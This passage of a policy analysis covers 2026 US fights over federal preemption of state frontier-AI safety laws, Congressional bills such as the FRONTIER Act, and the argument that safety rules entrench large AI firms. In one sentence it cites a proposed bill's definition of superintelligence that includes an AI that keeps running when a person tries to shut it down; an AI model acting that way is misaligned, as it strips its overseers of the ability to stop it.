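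The FTC concedes in its proposal that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing what it has done. If a developer adjusts a hiring model to comply with Colorado's law and tells the employer so, it has obeyed both Colorado and the FTC, and the two don't conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) suggests a possible reply, that state laws can still obstruct the federal law's purpose by pressing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. But a court would first have to accept the FTC's very broad idea of distortion.

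The form is also a problem, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but, unlike a rule, does not bind anyone. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, points out that Section 5 contains no language displacing state law, and that every state has its own consumer protection law. Courts presume that Congress did not mean to override the states unless it made this clear. Jung argues that the FTC would need a formal rule, with two rounds of public comment and evidence that the deception is widespread. That could easily take several years, and Trump may have left office by then.

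The proposal is also odd for a deregulatory administration. Moriarty argues that it makes little real case against state laws, while taking an aggressive view of the FTC's own power over AI companies. If every chatbot implicitly promises to be free of ideology, the FTC can investigate any developer whose chatbot's answers it considers slanted. The commission has no test for telling a deliberate slant from an honest mistake, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. Developers could respond with the argument xAI made against Colorado, that the government may not tell them what their models should output.

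None of this reaches the frontier safety laws. SB 53 doesn't require a company to change a single answer that its model gives.

### What the order leaves to the states

Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. They may add other topics to this list, which does not include frontier safety.

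These exceptions apply only to the proposal for Congress and don't restrict the Justice Department. Minnesota's legislature voted almost unanimously to ban "nudification" technology, which makes fake sexual images of real people. xAI sued three days before the ban took effect on 1 August 2026, and the department filed a statement supporting the company that month, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Citing Trump's order, the department objected that the ban was broader than federal law and would cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

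That may be a fair criticism of the drafting, but a state law does not conflict with a federal one merely by being stricter. The department also warned states against "excessive measures" that hinder national and economic security, though the law in question bans fake nudes. The administration promises to leave child safety to the states, but here it was helping the company that makes Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

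### Nobody appears to have sued over the frontier laws

As of early December 2026, there was no known lawsuit against the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes these laws from Colorado's, and the administration's legal campaign has so far focused on laws like Colorado's.

State AI laws therefore remain in force. A developer that ignored California's reporting deadline could not use the executive order as a defense, since the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. States have drawn the same conclusion. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and six months later *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states such as Illinois were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

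The absence of a lawsuit does not prove that the laws are constitutional, and no judge has considered whether SB 53's disclosures are compelled speech. But the Justice Department has had a task force for eleven months whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and both times it has acted, it supported a case that xAI had already started. It may be waiting for a company to complain, which the large developers, one of which endorsed the Illinois bill, have had little reason to do.

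That could change after 1 January 2027, when New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect, or in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. A developer that objects to the new duties could make the constitutional arguments without the president's help.

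## What would Congress put in place of state AI laws?

Congress can cancel a state AI law outright, which the executive order could not do. Members have tried several times since Trump returned to office. Their first attempt would have suspended state laws without replacing them, while the latest proposal would let states keep any rule stricter than the federal one.

### Two failures in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans changed it so that only states taking new broadband funding would have to comply. Neither version contained federal safety rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. He briefly agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety laws and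 for laws like the one in Tennessee that protects musicians from AI imitation.

Blackburn then backed out and forced a vote on removing the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. That count overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted with the majority once it was clear they had lost.

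In November Trump asked Congress to try again, and Republican leaders considered adding a block on state AI laws to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans were looking for a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud. Trump seemed unlikely to soften his opposition to frontier safety laws such as New York's, and he signed his executive order days later.

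### The White House's recommendations

The order directed Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations instead of a bill. They repeated the order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Under the recommendations, states could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House considers an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. They also could not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law, for example by defrauding pensioners. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control over their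 own use of AI.

The White House said little about catastrophic risk. It asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. It did not recommend that developers publish safety plans, submit to audits or report incidents, and it advised Congress against creating a new body to write AI rules. If Congress had followed this advice, it would have overridden California's SB 53 and put nothing similar in its place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection", and for frontier models that description is fair.

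The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws of every kind. Some of those laws, such as California's requirement that developers like OpenAI report incidents, are unlikely to make a small business delay buying AI software.

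### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and, in exchange, place federal safety duties on the largest developers.

States could still regulate how people use AI and would keep their general laws and common-law remedies, such as suing for negligence, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan's office said the draft's bar on state laws would reach a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content, and that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".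 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace all three states' frontier laws.

The federal duties would be similar to those in the state laws. They would apply to large frontier developers, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. Each developer would publish a safety plan and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, as in California. The definition of catastrophic risk is also much the same as the states', including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

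The audits would go further than any state law requires. Every six months, a licensed outside organisation would check whether the developer was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Illinois's auditors will check only whether the developer is following its plan. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

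The draft would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. CAISI would license the auditors, receive incident reports, evaluate models and write voluntary standards. It could pay technical experts more than the usual government scale allows. The official summary does not mention any power to block a model.

The bar on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time, though the official summary mentions an expiry only for the bar. If they all expired together, Congress would have to renew the bar on state laws to keep the audits.

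Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also opposed it (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios (2026, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*).

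### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that week, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it as a reason for the bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), she said an incident of this kind "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to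 LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) replaces the $500 million threshold with three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or begun to | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
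| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Register, publish a safety plan, and have a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Have a licensed organisation assess, at least every six months, whether safety measures are adequate |

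Counting spending as well as revenue changes who is covered. A company that earned $30 million a year for three years while spending $2 billion on development would count as large under this bill but not in California. But a laboratory that sold nothing would fall outside the second and third tiers no matter how much it spent. This is an odd gap, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has a product.

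The assessors would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the bill this means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One way to apply the test is to multiply them out. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion,

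and the model would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. Many people would not accept that risk, especially those who would suffer in the disaster and see little of the benefit. The more commercially valuable a model is, the easier the test becomes to pass. The Commerce Department could set minimum requirements for the assessments, but it would have to work within this definition.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the official summary of the June draft did not mention. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official,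 including the president, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. Amodei wants a defined procedure of this kind, although he would let the government act on a wider range of dangers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to the states

The FRONTIER Act would bar fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The ban appears to cover laws already in force, despite the word "new", because states could not "adopt or enforce" such rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

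States would keep their laws on child safety, the use of AI and their own purchases, along with laws that do not single out AI developers. California's rule on disclosing training data would probably also survive, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

This narrower bar makes the bill a poor answer to complaints about a patchwork of state laws. Tennessee's law against training companion chatbots is an obstacle for a small company, and the June draft would probably have preempted it because it regulates development. The FRONTIER Act would leave that law in place and preempt the three state frontier laws, which a company can already satisfy with largely the same documents. The case for the FRONTIER Act therefore depends on whether its safety rules are better than the states', and in several respects they are stricter.

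The federal duties would also start later. ARI welcomed some of the changes but objected that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support that objection. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its incident-reporting rule that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a federal reporting system, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their safety plans. The very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the department had licensed the first one able to take on a client. In the meantime, a developer would still have to publish a report with each new model and warn law enforcement within 24 hours of an incident that threatened lives. Congress could fix the problem by adding one sentence that delays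 preemption until the federal duties begin.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with what she calls "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. The new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

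### Three proposals from the Senate

Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive federal regulations for two years at a time, up to a total of ten. It would not change state laws. Since hardly any federal regulations deal with frontier models, it would help a company selling medical AI more than a developer worried about SB 53.

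Blackburn published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026, two days before the White House's recommendations. It would give AI developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to their users, and repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post. It would also override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The draft is consistent with her position in 2025, when she objected to removing state protections before Congress had passed federal ones.

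Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests, so the programme would not be a licensing system. The bill would leave state laws in force.

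### One California rule under each proposal

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. After a serious accident, its legislators might want to shorten that deadline to 48 hours.

| Proposal | Effect on the 15-day rule | Federal reporting rule | Could California require 48 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Suspended for ten years | None | No |
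| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Displaced | None | No |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Displaced for three years | 15 days | Not until the bar expired |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displaced permanently | 72 hours | No |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Displaced, because it is weaker | 72 hours, if she keeps that deadline | Yes |
| Cruz | None | None | Yes |
| Blackburn | Probably displaced | Federal duties on catastrophic risk | Probably not |
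| Hawley–Blumenthal | None | None, but testing is compulsory | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act would give Californians faster reports than they have now, but it would also set a ceiling, which states could not exceed with stricter rules. A federal floor with the same deadline would deliver reports just as fast and let states go further. That freedom would matter more if Congress failed to keep its own rule up to date. Congress has yet to pass a first rule, so a permanent ceiling looks risky. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said at a debate on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

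With a floor, someone also has to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal law. If California demanded reports within 48 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident, its law could be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage. The answer might depend on whether a court compared the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said at the same debate that the aim should be a "harmonized national approach". A federal floor cannot guarantee that, because states could still add stricter rules. Alan Butler of EPIC suggested writing the strongest state protections into federal law and letting courts deal with any state rule that directly conflicts with it. If Congress did this well, states would have less reason to add their own rules. It would also be the hardest version to pass, since it would extend Illinois's audits to the whole country.

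### Splits within both parties

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it was introduced. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that Congress needed to "get Jay's legislation done", meaning Obernolte's. But the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. Lieu had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

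On preemption, state legislators disagree more with Washington than with each other. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress in a letter to remove preemption from the draft, as Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Fiefia, one of the Republicans, had proposed a law for Utah earlier in the year much like California's, with published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote,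 and he plans to bring the bill back. Many things can decide a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn Republican voters against him.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The result shows that light regulation is unpopular, but not which rules people would choose. Respondents could have been thinking of deepfakes or job losses as easily as catastrophic risk.

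### After the midterms

In November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The exit poll is therefore hard to read as a mandate for frontier safety rules, since a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI.

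The incoming majority has promised many investigations but has not agreed on a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, said in October that he might create a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said whether he wants a joint committee on AI.

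Individual Democrats have gone much further than the leadership. Lieu wants developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington would require prompt reports of loss of control, dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna of California reportedly plans a ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until a long list of federal safeguards is in place.

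Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence in September. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Current models already speed up AI research, so whether the ban covers them could depend on whether a model must meet all of these criteria or only some.

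Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House in January. He favours federal safety requirements with independently verified standards and fines. Two Democrats and a Texas Republican will lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members.

None of them can pass a law without Republican votes. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the Senate rule that lets 41 members block most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if they finish with 259 seats, 31 Republican representatives. Trump needs Democratic votes just as much. If the two sides don't agree, the state laws will stay in force and states will probably pass more, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November.

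## Would safety rules shield the largest AI companies from competition?

Any safety bill in the new Congress will face the objection that strict rules would protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks has pressed this objection since October 2025. He argues that Anthropic asks for regulation because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Ferguson has made much the same charge, and Vance said in September that AI companies begging for rules looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", Hindustan Times reported.

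### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Sacks made the accusation soon after California enacted SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. He wrote on X that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He had been milder in May 2025, when he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but complained that Anthropic was exaggerating them. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, later collected these remarks.

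By August 2026 Sacks was attacking the industry-funded regulator that Hassabis had proposed and Amodei supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for their tests, that China would win as a result, and that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture". On 13 September, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they already had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

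After Amodei's second essay, he said, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he also said such rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building.

The competition argument against safety rules succeeds only if compliance has a high fixed cost that burdens challengers more than incumbents, incumbents are lobbying for the rules for that reason, and the public loses more from weaker competition than it gains in safety. Delay is a separate complaint, because waiting for approval can hurt a start-up even if the test is free. A company with 12 months of cash uses up a quarter of it during a three-month wait.

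### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A few firms each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they organise and lobby for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it.

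Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose an incumbent sells a service for $10, and a new rule adds 10 cents per sale to its costs but $2 to a small rival's. The rival has to raise its price or leave the market. If the incumbent can then charge $10.50 without losing customers, it gains 40 cents on every sale. If its sales hold steady, the incumbent gains whenever its price rises by more than its cost per sale.

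One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new major airline since 1938. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, uses the same example against Amodei. But the Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, so keeping competitors out was close to its purpose. Another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), handled most safety regulation. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the Board, but it kept the safety rules, and new airlines still entered the market. Amodei's plan looks more like the FAA. An agency that can block a product still has some power over who competes, though much less than one that assigns routes.

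### What happened in other industries

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is probably the best-studied recent case. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors and were more likely to drop small ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

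Drug regulation had larger effects. In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman blamed the law for most of the fall, although critics replied that the number had already been falling. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that small companies' research productivity dropped sharply. The largest companies suffered much less and gained sales because they faced fewer competitors, an outcome very close to the one Sacks fears.

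Evidence from banking shows that compliance burdens small firms more than large ones, but also that regulation's effect on competition can be overstated. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely, used a survey of American community banks and found that compliance took 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets, and 2.9% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. After the 2008 financial crisis, the founding of new banks almost stopped. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), by Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, modelled banks' decisions to enter the market and estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least 75% of the decline even without the new rules that many people blamed.

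So Sacks is right that compliance often burdens small firms more than large ones. But most of this evidence comes from rules that small firms had to obey, such as the GDPR, which applies even to a one-person app maker. SB 53 exempts such a person completely.

### A fixed cost at three sizes of company

If a safety law costs every covered company the same amount each year, the cost as a share of revenue is a thousand times higher for a company with a thousandth of a rival's revenue.

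| Yearly cost *F* | $50 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million | 2.2% | 0.22% | 0.0022% |
| $5 million | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| $50 million | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |

The smallest cost is Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's original bill. The other two are assumptions. Auditors and a few embedded evaluators might cost $5 million, and a demanding licensing system might cost $50 million. The largest company is roughly the size of Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue according to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*.

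The table supports Sacks's argument if there is no exemption. A cost of $5 million would be a serious problem for the smallest company and hardly noticeable to the largest. In practice, some costs vary, since a developer with more models files more reports, but writing a safety plan takes about as much work at a small laboratory as at a big one.

Comparing the cost of an audit with revenue overstates the burden on some start-ups, which rely on investors' money and may sell very little. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier would cover a company with just over $50 million in revenue if it had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years. For that company, a $5 million audit would cost about 10% of revenue but only 1.5% of average yearly development spending. The cost of computing would be a far bigger obstacle.

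### What a $500 million exemption changes

If the rule exempts every company that earns $500 million or less, the two smaller companies in the table pay nothing and the largest pays the same as before. This is the reverse of raising rivals' costs, because only the incumbent's costs rise. Such exemptions are Anthropic's main reply to the claim that safety rules shield large companies from competition. Jack Clark, one of its founders, argued in October 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors.

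The exemption doesn't help a challenger that has outgrown it. If compliance cost $5 million, a company with $600 million in revenue would spend 0.83% of its revenue on it, 83 times the share for the company with $50 billion. That is still a small share, but a cost of $50 million would take 8.3% of the challenger's revenue, enough to discourage investors.

Compliance costs also jump at the threshold. A company with exactly $500 million in revenue would owe the full *F* if it sold one dollar more. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs *F*/0.2 in extra sales to cover that cost. When *F* is $5 million, it needs $25 million in extra sales, which a company whose revenue doubles every year would reach in about 26 days. When *F* is $50 million, it needs $250 million, which would take the same company about seven months. Cheap rules are therefore unlikely to make an AI company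 stay small, but expensive ones might. Legislators could reduce the jump by phasing in duties, as the FRONTIER Act's three tiers partly do.

Sacks also objects to the level of a proposed computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, which is about a hundredth of what a leading model now takes to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the threshold in about 28 hours, but would need 116 days to train a leading model.

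This is a low threshold for a law about frontier models. But Amodei's company, which proposed the figure in its June framework, would apply the rules only to companies that also have high AI revenue or research spending. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earned $40 million and spent $100 million on research would be exempt. The low threshold would mostly cover wealthy companies whose models are well behind the frontier. Sacks's argument about scope therefore has some merit, but his argument about small firms is weaker.

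Start-ups dispute how much such exemptions help them, as Lawfare noted about the $500 million thresholds in California and New York. Besides the indirect costs that Engine describes, a large customer might demand an audit that the law doesn't require of an exempt start-up. Exemptions also weaken safety oversight. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Raising the thresholds can protect more challengers, but it leaves more models unchecked.

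### Open-weight developers

Sacks's worry about competition is most convincing for open-weight models. In July 2026 he accused Anthropic of wanting to treat Chinese open-weight models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He said this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). As examples, he said that Cursor and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, had both built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The dispute was about copying rather than safety rules, but it shows how restricting a model can hurt start-ups that build on it.

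Some safety duties are also hard for open-weight developers to meet however much they spend, because they can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), a piece on a little-known commentary site, argues that duties to protect weights and submit to outside testing together put pressure on open releases. A revenue exemption doesn't help an open-weight developer like Meta, which could easily afford the paperwork but is far too large to qualify.

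Careful drafting can remove part of the problem. California's law requires developers to explain how they secure *unreleased* weights, so a company doesn't break the law by publishing them. Testing requirements are harder to reconcile with open release, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Testing open-weight models more strictly would therefore be reasonable, and it would burden their developers for a reason unrelated to protecting Anthropic.

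Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. He also doubts that these models would spread power very widely, since whoever owns the most chips can still get the most out of them. Even if he is right, a start-up that can download a good model for free has more bargaining power than one that has to rent Claude. Townhall adds that cheap open models threaten companies that have been losing money. By its figures, Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, while Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year. Anthropic therefore has a plausible commercial reason to want limits on open-weight models, whatever its actual motive.

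### Do the big companies want rules for this reason?

Incumbents have sometimes admitted that rules can help them. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying in 2018 that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to comply, while a smaller one might struggle. He was talking about social media, but the remark is unusually frank evidence that executives understand this advantage.

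The record on frontier AI is mixed. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it became law, and OpenAI waited until afterwards to say it could live with the law. This suggests that most large companies did not at first see the law as an advantage. By late 2026 more of them supported regulation, but this was also after the Hugging Face attack, which gave them an honest reason to change their minds. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate claims to judge that Amodei and Clark were not faking their concern.

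Some of the evidence about motive is hearsay. Gavin Baker, an investor, said that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks replied that Amodei himself had not addressed the claim.

A rule that makes only the best models wait 60 to 90 days would reduce Anthropic's lead by giving a challenger time to catch up, as Amodei himself argues. But the effect depends on how officials apply the rule. If every company had to wait when it reached the same level of capability, the challenger would face the same delay later and the leader would keep its advantage.

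The voluntary accord of September 2026 suggests how regulatory capture could work in practice. AI Central notes that the signatories already had most of what the accord asks for, including safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn these measures into law over time. If Congress did so, the signatories would have to spend little more, while a mid-sized competitor would have to build everything from scratch. But the signatories included Meta and Nvidia, which are usually on the other side of this argument, so the accord is weak evidence of a plot by Anthropic and OpenAI.

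Even if AI companies support regulation out of self-interest, that wouldn't make the case for it wrong. A company that sells smoke alarms would profit from a law requiring them, but house fires are still a real danger. The company's motive is a reason to check its evidence and to stop it from writing a technical standard that only its own alarms can pass. Both precautions make sense for AI as well.

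Opposing rules can be just as profitable as supporting them. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk told Trump they worried about who would sit on Hassabis's proposed regulator, and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The worry is reasonable, but Meta and Musk's xAI compete with those companies, and Nvidia earns more when everybody trains more models. People in both camps have also given money to Trump's causes. Huang donated towards the new White House ballroom, and Greg Brockman, who now wants limits on superintelligence, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's side.

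### Sacks's investments

Sacks is an interested party too. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* described him in March 2026 as a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017. While he was AI czar, the Office of Government Ethics made the firm sell some of its AI holdings but let it keep others. Its portfolio includes SpaceX, which Musk runs, and many AI start-ups. The Hindustan Times story reports that some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, but it does not indicate that they found anything improper.

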